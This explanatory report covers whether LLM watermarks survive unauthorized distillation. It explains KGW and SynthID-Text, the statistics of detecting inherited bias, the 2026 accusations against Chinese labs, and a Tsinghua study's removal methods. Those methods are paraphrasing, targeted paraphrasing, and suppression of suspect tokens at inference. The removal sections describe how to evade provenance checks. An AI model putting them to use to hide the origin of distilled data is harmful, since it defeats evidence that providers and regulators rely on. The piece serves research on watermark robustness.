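# Watermark Radioactivity and Its Removal: Can LLM Watermarks Stop Unauthorized Distillation?

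## Distillation, watermarks and the claim under test

Knowledge distillation means training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A watermark here is a statistical preference for certain tokens (words or pieces of words). A secret key sets the preference, and anyone who has the key can test for it. Students can pick up a trace of that preference in training, an effect that Tom Sander and colleagues called radioactivity in 2024. If the trace lasts, a company could use it to catch a rival that trained on its model's answers without permission.

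Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, asked whether the watermark's trace remains when the rival tries to remove it. Their distiller sees only the teacher's answers, as an ordinary customer would, and has no access to the probabilities behind them or to the watermark detector. They concluded that, on the small models they tested, such a distiller can remove the trace and keep the teacher's knowledge. They presented the work in July 2025 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, and published their code. Leyi Pan and Aiwei Liu were at Tsinghua University, and Pan did the work during an internship at Zhipu AI, which developed the teacher model used in the experiments. In 2026, US agencies named Zhipu, now called Z.AI, among six Chinese companies they accused of unauthorized distillation.

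### Who may distil, and who may not

Developers routinely distil their own models to get a small, cheap model that keeps most of the original's ability. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this authorized distillation, and uses the same term for training on an open model whose licence permits it. A developer distilling its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations or its full probabilities for each token. An outsider usually has only the teacher's text and has to collect a great deal of it.

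Providers use contracts to try to stop outsiders from distilling their models. Pan and colleagues quote three sets of terms. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to "use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's terms prohibit using its services to build competing products, which includes training AI models. Meta's licence for Llama 2 went further and prohibited using the outputs to improve any other large language model, competitor or not, except Llama 2 derivatives. Unauthorized distillation therefore breaches the provider's terms, but it can be technically identical to authorized distillation. The breach would show in the origin of the training data rather than in the training method, and the distiller has good reason to keep that origin private.

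The obvious motive for these clauses is money. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a competitor can acquire capabilities through distillation in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. The other common argument is about safety, since a student model can learn a teacher's capabilities without learning to refuse what the teacher's developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that distillation undermines American export controls on chips. It has long campaigned for those controls, so its account of the threat is not disinterested.

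### The campaigns of 2026

In the same account, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Since Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. OpenAI and Google reported attacks on their own models in the same month, and Google's case involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

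The US government took up the matter in April with a White House memo, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation the next day. The agencies have not released the raw access logs behind it, as 三村 (2026) pointed out on a Japanese security news site in *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど*.

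Outsiders have some reason to want those logs, because the agencies' dates don't fit their list of sources. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and tie it to the R1 and V3 models. But they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain the mismatch, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

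Anthropic based its attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against that company's public product roadmap. This is evidence about who collected text, but it bears only indirectly on what a model was later trained on, and it depends on the provider noticing the traffic. A watermark that the student inherits would supply evidence about the training itself, because the key's holder could look for it in the finished model, however the distiller got the text.

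So far, though, the official advice does not include watermarking. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate actions: detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence between companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists more detailed mitigations, from rate limits and access controls to degrading a suspect's answers without telling the account holder, but watermarking is not among them. Anthropic does not list it among its own defences either.

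Researchers treat watermarking as one of the main options. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) divides the technical defences into two classes, anti-distillation and API watermarking. Anti-distillation makes the teacher's answers less useful as training material, which is the purpose of the agencies' altered answers. The best existing anti-distillation methods also make the teacher noticeably worse for honest users. API watermarking leaves a mark in the answers that the provider can later verify in the student.

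### How a watermark gets into the text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing the result by the sum of these values over the whole vocabulary. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Of the two main watermarks in the Tsinghua study, one changes the scores and the other changes the draw.

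KGW, which John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping, Yuxin Wen and colleagues published in 2023, changes the token scores. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the software runs the last few tokens through a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input and key. The software uses the result to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens ("green" in the literature) and all the others ("red"). It then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every favoured token and draws the next token as usual. The division changes from one position to the next because the preceding tokens change.

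Adding δ to the score of a token on the list multiplies its odds against any token off the list by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If two words each have a 50% chance and only one is on the list, that word's chance rises to about 88%. If a word off the list has a 99.9% chance, its chance stays above 99%. The watermark therefore mainly affects the text where the model has more than one likely word, and it is weak in passages where that rarely happens.

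SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google has built into its Gemini chatbots, chooses each token through a tournament and leaves the model's scores unchanged. A hash of the preceding tokens determines m functions, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The software draws 2^m candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may be drawn several times. It then pairs the candidates, and the one in each pair with the higher value under the first function advances. Each later round uses the next function, until one token is left.

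With m = 2 there are four candidates. Suppose the model is finishing "the weather will be" and draws sunny, mild, sunny and cold. The first function gives sunny 0 and both mild and cold 1, so mild and cold each beat sunny in their pairs. The second function gives mild 1 and cold 0, so the software outputs "mild". A reader sees nothing odd, because the model might have chosen any of the candidates without the watermark. The key's holder can recompute the values for each token of a finished text and average them. Unmarked text should average about one half, and marked text averages higher.

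The number of preceding tokens in the hash strongly affects what a student learns. It is usually expressed as the window size, n, which counts the next token plus the n−1 tokens before it. With n = 3, the two preceding tokens determine which tokens the watermark favours. With n = 1, the watermark favours one fixed list of tokens throughout the text.

### What the key's holder counts

To test a text for KGW, the key's holder needs the text and the key, and can do without the model. The detector works out the favoured list at every position and counts how often the actual token was on it. Call that count G, the number of tokens T, and the favoured share of the vocabulary γ. If no watermark is present and each token lands on the list with probability γ, the expected count is γT and its standard deviation is √(γ(1−γ)T). The z-score is the distance between the two counts, measured in standard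 deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

With γ = 0.5, a text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 15.8. If it contains 520, z is about 1.3 and the p-value is about 0.10. This means that about one unmarked text in ten would have a count at least that high by chance, so the result is too weak to support accusing a competitor. If a text of 100,000 tokens has the same share of favoured tokens, it contains 52,000, which is 2,000 more than expected. The standard deviation is only about 158, so z is about 12.6 and the p-value is below 10⁻³⁶.

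The preference is equally weak in both texts. The excess of favoured tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random scatter grows only with its square root, so a fixed bias gives a z-score that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. For γ = 0.5 and an excess share of ε, the formula reduces to z = 2ε√T. An excess of two percentage points reaches z = 4 at 10,000 tokens, one percentage point at 40,000, and 0.2 points at a million.

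The results in Pan and colleagues closely follow this square-root law. For a student trained on KGW text with n = 1, the median p-value was about 10⁻²⁸ on samples of 1,000 tokens, 10⁻⁵⁴ on 2,000 and 10⁻⁸¹ on 3,000. These correspond to z-scores of roughly 11, 15.6 and 19, which are very nearly proportional to the square roots of the sample lengths.

When a report claims that a watermark has been removed, its p-value means little without the number of tokens tested. A test that finds no watermark in a few thousand tokens limits how large the remaining bias could be, but it doesn't show that the bias is zero, and a test on a larger sample might still detect it.

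The law also magnifies departures from γ that no watermark caused. In the unwatermarked condition for SynthID-Text with n = 1, the median p-value was 0.967 at 1,000 tokens, 0.995 at 2,000 and 0.999 at 3,000. Those students scored below chance, and further below it as more text was tested. Because one fixed set of values applies to the whole text, a few very common words with low values could cause this drift. The drift made a false accusation less likely here, but under another key the common words might have high values and make one more likely. A careful examiner therefore compares the suspect model with models known not to have been trained on the watermarked output, instead of relying on the formula alone.

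### The protective claim

A watermark does not block a single training run. The case for it as a protection against distillation is an argument in several steps:

1. The provider marks the text that the distiller collects.
2. The student inherits the mark strongly enough for a test to find it.
3. The distiller cannot remove the mark at a cost it would accept.
4. A test of the suspect model is reliable evidence, which means that it catches students of the marked teacher and clears other models.
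5. That evidence deters distillers, or allows a provider, a court or a government to act against them.

The conclusion depends on all five. The provider decides the first, and the fifth depends on law and politics. Experiments can provide evidence about the second, third and fourth, and the Tsinghua study mainly addresses the third.

The "cost" of removing the mark includes any loss of the ability the student gained from the teacher, the computing the removal takes, and any slowdown in the finished model. The claim has to consider cost because a distiller can always remove the mark by discarding the teacher's text. If removal destroyed most of what the student had learned, the watermark would still have protected the teacher, even with no mark left to find.

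The fourth premise can fail in two ways. The test can miss a student model, so that the provider loses a case it should have won, or it can wrongly implicate a developer who copied nothing. A provider that suspects a rival will rarely know which of its answers the rival trained on, so Pan and colleagues prompted their student models with material that was not in the training data. Access to the suspect model also varies. If its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, an examiner can run it at will and inspect its probabilities. Otherwise, the examiner has only the text it returns through a chat window or paid interface.

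## Inheritance: when a student model picks up the watermark

Watermarks can protect against unauthorized distillation only if the student inherits the mark strongly enough for a test to find it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues defined this inheritance exactly in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They took the term "radioactivity" from earlier work on images, in which researchers altered pictures so that any classifier trained on them would carry a trace.

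Sander and colleagues define radioactivity using a statistical test whose null hypothesis covers every suspect model not trained on the teacher's outputs. If the test can reject that hypothesis with a p-value below α, the teacher is "α-radioactive" for that test. They define the radioactivity of a particular dataset in the same way.

One test can therefore miss a watermark in a student that a more sensitive test would detect. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a looser definition, a student that "inherits a detectable token bias", but whether a bias is detectable also depends on the test.

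### The first experiments

Sander and colleagues distinguished examiners by whether they have the suspect model's weights or only its text, and by whether they have a record of the answers that the model's developer collected. They considered an examiner without the record the most realistic case, since a distiller can use other people's accounts to hide its identity.

In the main experiment, Llama-2-chat-7B generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a KGW watermark at n = 3. Llama-1-7B was then trained on mixtures with a watermarked share of 0 to 100%. With a record of the answers, a 1% share was enough for p-values below 10⁻³⁰ in the open-weight test and below 10⁻¹⁰ in the black-box test. Without the record, the open-weight test reached 10⁻⁵ at a 5% share, and the black-box test needed about 10%.

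The ordinary watermark detector was too weak to detect the watermark in a student model. The hash assigns a list of favoured tokens to each sequence of preceding tokens, so the student can learn to favour those tokens only after sequences that appeared in its training data. Tokens that follow other sequences add noise. In the black-box test, Sander and colleagues therefore scored only tokens that followed sequences found in the teacher's watermarked text. In the open-weight test, they fed the teacher's text through the student and scored its prediction at each position.

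They also had to leave out repeated sequences and those already in the prompt, because a model can copy favoured tokens from a watermarked prompt without having trained on watermarked text. When they left such copies in, the black-box test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never seen watermarked training data.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* while studying a different question. They wanted to know whether a model could learn to write watermarked text by itself, since users of an open model can switch off watermarking software. They trained Llama 2 7B on 640,000 watermarked passages written by another copy of the model, roughly 164 million tokens. With KGW, the median p-value on student texts of only 200 tokens was 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ at n = 1, 8 × 10⁻⁷ at n = 2 and 0.1 at n = 3. At n = 1, the watermark was almost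 as strong in the student's text as in the teacher's.

Gu and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full probabilities, which an outside distiller doesn't get. In that setup, five times as much training lowered the p-value at n = 3 from 0.1 to 0.012. A student can evidently learn a watermark with a wider window, but it needs far more text.

### The Tsinghua set-up

Pan and colleagues built on both of these results. Their teacher, GLM-4-9b-chat, generated 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from a prompt modelled on the one Sander and colleagues used, with answers of under 100 words. They trained two students, Llama-7b and the newer, smaller Llama-3.2-1b, for three passes over the pairs. To look for the watermark, they prompted the students with text from C4, a large collection of web pages unrelated to the training data. They divided the output into equal-sized samples and reported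 the median p-value.

These conditions favoured inheritance. All of the training text carried the watermark, and Pan and colleagues call their KGW setting (δ = 3) relatively strong. For SynthID-Text, they chose a variant that marks every token. Another variant leaves a token unmarked if the same preceding tokens have already occurred in the text, which protects quality but weakens the watermark.

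### Frequent sequences and narrow windows

A student has to learn the watermark separately for each sequence of preceding tokens. With n = 2, the teacher favours one set of tokens after "the" and another after "of", and the student can learn each preference only from examples of that word. Pan and colleagues found that the more often a sequence occurred in the training data, the more strongly the student favoured the watermark's tokens after it. After sequences with a frequency of 5 in 100,000 or less, the student behaved almost like one trained on unmarked text. If the training pairs were about as long as those in the experiment by Sander and colleagues, that threshold is about 1,400 occurrences.

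Window size matters so much largely because longer windows allow far more token sequences. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 sequences of one token, about a billion of two and about 33 trillion of three. With the same amount of training text, the student sees fewer examples of each sequence, and when it writes, it more often encounters sequences that were not in its training text. Pan and colleagues add that preferences tied to shorter sequences are simpler to learn.

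The table gives their results for Llama-7b on million-token samples. The third column is calculated from their KGW p-values, using the z-score formula with half the vocabulary favoured.

| Window size (n) | KGW, median p-value | KGW, favoured tokens in the student's text | SynthID-Text, median p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁹ | 67% | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰²⁸ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 55% | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
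| 3 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 50.5% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 50.05% | 0.64 |

The p-values at n = 1 and n = 2 are extremely small because a million tokens is far more than the test needs there. At n = 3 the KGW bias is only half a percentage point, and it takes roughly a million tokens to make it unmistakable. The n = 4 result could mean that the student inherited no watermark, or that the trace is too faint to detect with a million tokens.

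Sander and colleagues had already seen the same decline. In black-box tests on 30,000 tokens, with all of the training text watermarked, their average p-value for KGW rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ at n = 2 to 10⁻¹⁰ at n = 3 and 0.04 at n = 5. They also found that detection was much stronger on text that resembled the training data. A student trained on watermarked English gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ when it wrote English, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages, which share few token sequences with the training data.

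### Other students, teachers and watermarks

The results for n = 4 come from Llama-7b alone and may not generalise to other students. Llama-3.2-1b, the other student, inherited both KGW and SynthID-Text more strongly than Llama-7b at every window size from 1 to 3. For KGW at n = 3, its p-value on a million tokens was about 10⁻⁸⁷. For SynthID-Text at n = 3, it was about 10⁻³², whereas Llama-7b had shown no detectable watermark (p = 0.58).

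Even the 0.58 needs careful interpretation, because the unwatermarked student scored well below chance on the same test (p = 0.99). Llama-7b scored slightly higher than that student, but the gap did not grow with sample size, as it would have if Llama-7b had inherited a steady bias.

Other experiments did not find that smaller students inherit more of the watermark. Sander and colleagues got nearly the same result from students with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) tested much smaller models and found that the larger ones inherited more. On C4 text, their p-value fell from 0.17 for a student with 70 million parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for one with 410 million. Their setting was unusual because many parties trained copies of the model separately and a server averaged the changes. Llama-7b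 and Llama-3.2-1b also differ in age and in how they divide text into tokens, so size may explain little of the difference between their results.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, tested a much wider range of students. They trained 1,200 models of 24 kinds at each of three window sizes, using mathematical reasoning from a watermarked DeepSeek model. The black-box test of Sander and colleagues, set to a 5% false positive rate, detected 71% of the students at the narrowest window, 52% at the middle one and 20% at the widest. Each student was trained on only 1,900 worked solutions, so these rates may understate how detectable the watermark would be after a large distillation campaign.

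The decline in detection with window size therefore holds well beyond Llama-7b, but the starting point varies widely. At the narrowest window, the test detected every student of some kinds and only 7% of another kind. Detection also depended on the teacher. With the same student and the widest window, the test detected 93% of the models that had learned from Llama-3.1-8B and 18% of those that had learned from gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Pan and colleagues used a single teacher, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

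The choice of watermark made less difference in this larger experiment. With the narrowest window, Chang and colleagues detected students trained on SynthID-Text output 64% of the time and students trained on KGW output 58% of the time. The large gap between the two watermarks in Llama-7b may therefore come from the particular settings and models rather than from anything basic about SynthID-Text.

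A provider can also make a wide window easier to learn. At n = 3, MinHash, a variant of KGW, chooses which tokens to favour based only on whichever of the two preceding tokens has the lower number in the vocabulary. This leaves the student far fewer preferences to learn. On a million tokens from Llama-7b, Pan and colleagues measured a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴¹ for MinHash, compared with 10⁻²³ for ordinary KGW.

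The evidence conflicts on whether students inherit KTH, a watermark that takes its random numbers from a long fixed list and ignores the preceding tokens. Pan and colleagues found hardly any trace of it in either student (p = 0.31 and 0.32), and Huang and colleagues found no trace of a closely related version. Gu and colleagues, however, taught a student KTH and got a median p-value of 10⁻⁴, the lowest their test could return. Pan and colleagues tested only 256 tokens at a time, and KTH had made their teacher's answers shorter and less likely to follow the required format. Their result may be due as much to poor training data as to KTH being hard to learn.

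Since Pan and colleagues published their study, Anthropic has begun marking text from new Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). The key and "a few words that come before" determine each word choice. If "a few words" means at least two tokens, n is 3 or more. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, inheritance at n = 3 depended on which student model was trained on the text.

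### Students with several teachers

A distiller can also collect text from more than one provider, as the US agencies say DeepSeek did. Pan and colleagues tested whether several teachers' watermarks would interfere with each other in a student, even if the distiller didn't try to remove them.

In their most extreme case, two teachers used KGW with exactly opposite keys, so that each favoured the tokens the other disfavoured. Each supplied half of the 200,000 training pairs. The two preferences cancelled, and the p-value for the first key rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28. However, independent providers would not hold opposite keys. With independent random keys, the two favoured lists agree on some tokens and disagree on others, and neither systematically cancels the other.

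The combination of KGW and SynthID-Text is closer to real conditions. Anthropic points out that another provider's watermark would have a different key and might use a different method, and around 190 signatories have joined the EU code under which Anthropic marks its text. When each watermark covered half of the training pairs, the p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for KGW and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text.

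These losses look dramatic largely because they are reported as p-values. Converting the p-values in the study's table to z-scores, which Pan and colleagues did not do, gives a drop from about 10.9 to 5.7 for KGW and from about 6.4 to 2.7 for SynthID-Text. Both scores fall by roughly half, as expected if the student's bias shrinks in proportion to the share of its data that carries the watermark.

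Since the z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, a larger sample can make up for the lower score. Regaining the original score would take about 3.7 times as many tokens for KGW and about 5.7 times for SynthID-Text. The single-teacher figures match the study's results for 10,000 tokens at n = 2, so an examiner would need roughly 40,000 to 60,000 tokens, a modest amount of text.

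Pan and colleagues then increased the number of teachers, each using KGW with its own random key, and kept the total training data constant. The watermarks became harder to detect as teachers were added, while the students' scores on MTBench, a test of written answers, stayed about the same. They concluded that a distiller who mixes enough sources can make distillation untraceable.

That conclusion holds for a sample of fixed size, but the examiner can collect more text. If ten teachers each supply a tenth of the data and the bias shrinks in proportion, each provider needs about a hundred times as many tokens for the same confidence. At n = 2 that would mean a million tokens instead of 10,000, which an examiner could plausibly collect. At n = 3 it could mean 100 million instead of a million, and a provider would struggle to collect that many from a rival's paid service without being noticed.

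The dilution also depends on the rest of the training data. Sander and colleagues trained students on data that was 10% watermarked. In the open-weight test, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁵ when the rest was unmarked text from the same teacher, and about 10⁻³² when it was human-written. They suspect that human writing shares fewer token sequences with the watermarked text, so it does less to overwrite the preferences the student learned from that text.

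## Removal: what the study tried and what it cost

Mixing several teachers weakens each watermark as a side effect. Pan and colleagues also tested three methods that a distiller could use deliberately:

- Untargeted rewriting (UP) takes place before training. A paraphrasing model rewrites the teacher's answers, and the student trains on the new versions. The distiller needs only the paraphraser.
- Targeted rewriting (TP) also takes place before training and uses the same paraphraser, but the software lowers the scores of tokens that the watermark seems to favour. The distiller therefore needs an estimate of the watermark's preferences.
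- Neutralization (WN) comes after training. The student learns from the teacher's original answers, and the software lowers the scores of the suspect tokens whenever the student generates text. The distiller needs the same estimate, and has to control the software that runs the student.

Pan and colleagues made the estimate from the distiller's own models and data, without the key, the detector or any knowledge of which watermark the teacher used.

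### Why removal can spare knowledge

A student's knowledge of the world depends on long stretches of text. The right token after "water boils at" depends on the whole phrase, and perhaps on an earlier sentence about altitude. A watermark with n = 2 depends only on the word "at", so it favours the same next tokens in a recipe as in a train timetable.

Pan and colleagues checked this difference on 1,000 passages that all ended in "the". Training on unmarked answers changed the student's next-token predictions in ways that varied by passage. Watermarked answers added a change that was much the same in every passage. A correction that depends only on the last few tokens can therefore counter the watermark while leaving most of the student's knowledge intact.

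A second advantage of WN is that the student still trains on the teacher's own words. With UP and TP, it trains on a paraphraser's version, so its training data includes any mistakes or clumsy wording the paraphraser adds.

### Detection before and after

The table gives the median p-values for the largest sample that Pan and colleagues tested in each case.

| Student and watermark | Tokens tested | No removal | UP | TP | WN |
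|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7b, KGW, n = 1 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Llama-7b, KGW, n = 2 | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Llama-7b, KGW, n = 3 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Llama-7b, SynthID-Text, n = 1 | 3,000 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Llama-7b, SynthID-Text, n = 2 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |
| Llama-7b, SynthID-Text, n = 3 | 1 million | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
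| Llama-3.2-1b, KGW, n = 1 | 3,000 | 10⁻¹⁰⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1b, KGW, n = 2 | 30,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1b, KGW, n = 3 | 1 million | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.20 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.2-1b, SynthID-Text, n = 1 | 3,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.2-1b, SynthID-Text, n = 2 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.2-1b, SynthID-Text, n = 3 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻³² | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

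UP did not fully remove the watermark when the student had learned it well. On Llama-7b, it left clear evidence of KGW at n = 1 and n = 2. On Llama-3.2-1b, which had inherited more of the watermark, it also left evidence of KGW at n = 3 and SynthID-Text at n = 2. But UP weakened the watermark more than is apparent from the p-values. For KGW at n = 2 on Llama-7b, ordinary paraphrasing reduced the z-score from about 18.8 to 5.2, removing nearly three quarters of the bias.

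TP left no sign of a watermark in any case, and its lowest p-value at any sample size was 0.18. WN also raised every p-value in the table above 0.01, the level above which Pan and colleagues treat text as similar to unmarked text. They tried WN on two variants of KGW, including MinHash at n = 3, which both students had inherited strongly. After WN, a million tokens from either student showed no excess of favoured tokens.

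The study lists the same 18 baseline p-values, to three digits, for the unmarked versions of both students. Two models with different vocabularies are very unlikely to produce the same values by chance, so one of them probably lacks its own baseline.

### Does WN remove the watermark completely?

According to the abstract, TP and WN "thoroughly eliminate" inherited watermarks. The results support this for TP but are less clear for WN, because some of its p-values keep falling as the sample grows. The table shows this for KGW at n = 2 on Llama-7b. The z-scores are calculated from the study's p-values, and the fourth column shows how the first z-score would grow with the sample if the bias stayed fixed.

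| Tokens | p-value after WN | z-score after WN | z-score expected from a fixed bias | z-score, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.099 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.05 |
| 20,000 | 0.034 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 0.13 |
| 30,000 | 0.012 | 2.24 | 2.23 | 0.35 |

The scores follow the square-root law almost exactly. They correspond to an excess of about 0.65 percentage points of favoured tokens, down from 5.4 points before removal, so WN seems to have removed about seven eighths of the bias.

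If the residue is real, a larger sample would reveal it. By extrapolation, the p-value would drop below 0.01 at about 33,000 tokens, and at 300,000 tokens the z-score would reach about 7, for a p-value near 10⁻¹². Pan and colleagues stopped at 30,000 tokens in this case, although they had tested the untreated student on a million tokens with the same watermark. Repeating that million-token test after WN would have shown whether the residue is real.

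The unmarked score also rises with sample size, but much less. At the same rate it would reach about 1.1 at 300,000 tokens, leaving a gap of about 6 between the treated student and the baseline. If the three rows regroup the same generated text, they amount to one measurement of the bias, and the steady growth is weaker evidence than it looks. The study doesn't report how many samples lie behind each median, so the margin of error is hard to estimate.

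The z-score after WN grew with the number of tokens in two other Llama-7b results. It rose from 1.4 at 1,000 tokens to 2.3 at 3,000 for KGW at n = 1, and from 1.0 at 10,000 tokens to 1.7 at 30,000 for SynthID-Text at n = 2. On Llama-3.2-1b, it grew only for SynthID-Text at n = 2. None of the TP results showed this growth, and neither did the n = 3 results for WN, even on a million tokens.

In one n = 3 result, for KGW on Llama-3.2-1b, the z-score after WN instead fell from about −0.9 at 100,000 tokens to −1.6 at 300,000 and −2.9 at a million. WN may have overcorrected slightly, making the student avoid the tokens its teacher favoured. The standard test would miss this because it detects only an excess of those tokens. An examiner who knew how unmarked models score could also test for a shortage.

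More of a stronger watermark survives removal. When Pan and colleagues raised KGW's δ from 3 to 5, the p-value after the usual WN correction was 0.003 at 10,000 tokens and 6 × 10⁻⁷ at 30,000. A stronger correction raised the p-value at 30,000 tokens to 0.011. They consider δ = 5 unrealistic for a commercial service because it would noticeably harm the teacher's answers. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks*, also found that WN removed the watermark incompletely on Llama-3.2-1b, where the median p-value for KGW at its shortest window rose only from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

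### What the students lost

Pan and colleagues measured knowledge with three benchmarks. ARC Challenge has multiple-choice questions on science, and TruthfulQA has multiple-choice questions on common misconceptions. MTBench scores written answers out of 10. The ranges below cover both watermarks at all three window sizes.

| Test and student | Before distillation | Distilled, no removal | UP | TP | WN |
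|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (%), Llama-7b | 41.8 | 43.6–47.8 | 38.7–44.0 | 38.4–42.8 | 43.7–46.4 |
| ARC Challenge (%), Llama-3.2-1b | 31.7 | 34.0–37.1 | 30.7–34.3 | 28.4–32.6 | 35.0–36.6 |
| TruthfulQA (%), Llama-7b | 34.1 | 38.8–44.6 | 37.8–43.2 | 36.0–40.9 | 41.9–46.3 |
| TruthfulQA (%), Llama-3.2-1b | 37.7 | 37.8–41.4 | 37.2–39.5 | 35.0–39.4 | 38.2–44.1 |
| MTBench, Llama-7b | 2.64 | 3.86–4.24 | 2.90–3.40 | 2.01–3.04 | 3.67–4.16 |
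| MTBench, Llama-3.2-1b | 2.78 | 2.88–3.21 | 1.28–1.87 | 1.16–1.31 | 2.83–3.20 |

Rewriting the teacher's answers did the most damage on MTBench. Llama-7b lost more than half of its gain from distillation in nearly every case. Llama-3.2-1b scored between 1.2 and 1.9, below the 2.78 it had scored before distillation.

With WN, the student's score stayed within 5% of the untreated student's in 28 of 36 comparisons, and seven of the other eight were improvements. On MTBench, Llama-7b kept at least 84% of its gain from distillation, whichever watermark was used.

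The results for Llama-3.2-1b are harder to interpret because distillation had improved its written answers so little. The one large loss under WN, with SynthID-Text at n = 2, lowered its MTBench score from 3.11 to 2.83, a 9% drop that erased most of the 0.33-point gain from distillation. With KGW at n = 1, WN raised the score from 2.88 to 3.20. The study gives one score per condition and no error bars, and some of these changes are probably noise.

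Pan and colleagues also applied WN to students whose teacher had no watermark, and the students' scores changed by between −2.5% and +5.9%. A distiller who doesn't know whether the teacher's text is watermarked could therefore use WN as a precaution with little loss in performance.

### Computing costs

Pan and colleagues ran everything on eight Nvidia H800 chips. Preparation took 31.8 hours for UP, 37.1 for TP and 3.6 for WN. Paraphrasing the training pairs took up most of the time for UP and TP. WN uses no paraphraser, and its 3.6 hours include about an hour to train the student.

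UP and TP add no computation when the finished model runs. WN adds 0.0068 seconds to every token, or about 3.4 seconds to a 500-token answer. Pan and colleagues call this a slight delay, but it would matter to a company that sells fast answers. A service that produces 50 tokens a second for each user would slow to about 37.

None of these drawbacks would stop a large developer. If the pairs were as long as those in the experiment by Sander and colleagues, UP took roughly 9,000 chip-hours per billion tokens. A company with a thousand such chips could do that overnight. The more serious drawback of rewriting is the loss of quality, and how much is lost depends on the paraphraser.

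### Rewriting with a newer model

Pan and colleagues used Dipper, a paraphraser from 2023. Three years later, Chang and colleagues used a Qwen language model to rewrite the reasoning in a watermarked teacher's solutions to maths problems, keeping the final answers. Students trained on the rewritten solutions lost no ability. They scored above 77% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 68 to 69% for students trained on the originals. The two experiments measured different skills, and keeping the correct final answers probably helped. Even so, the heavy losses on MTBench in Pan and colleagues' experiment may be due more to Dipper than to rewriting in general.

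The newer rewriting also made the watermark harder to detect with tests that use only text. Without rewriting, Chang and colleagues' test detected every student at a 5% false positive rate. After moderate rewriting, it detected between 5% and 33% of them, depending on window size. After mild rewriting, it still detected at least 90%.

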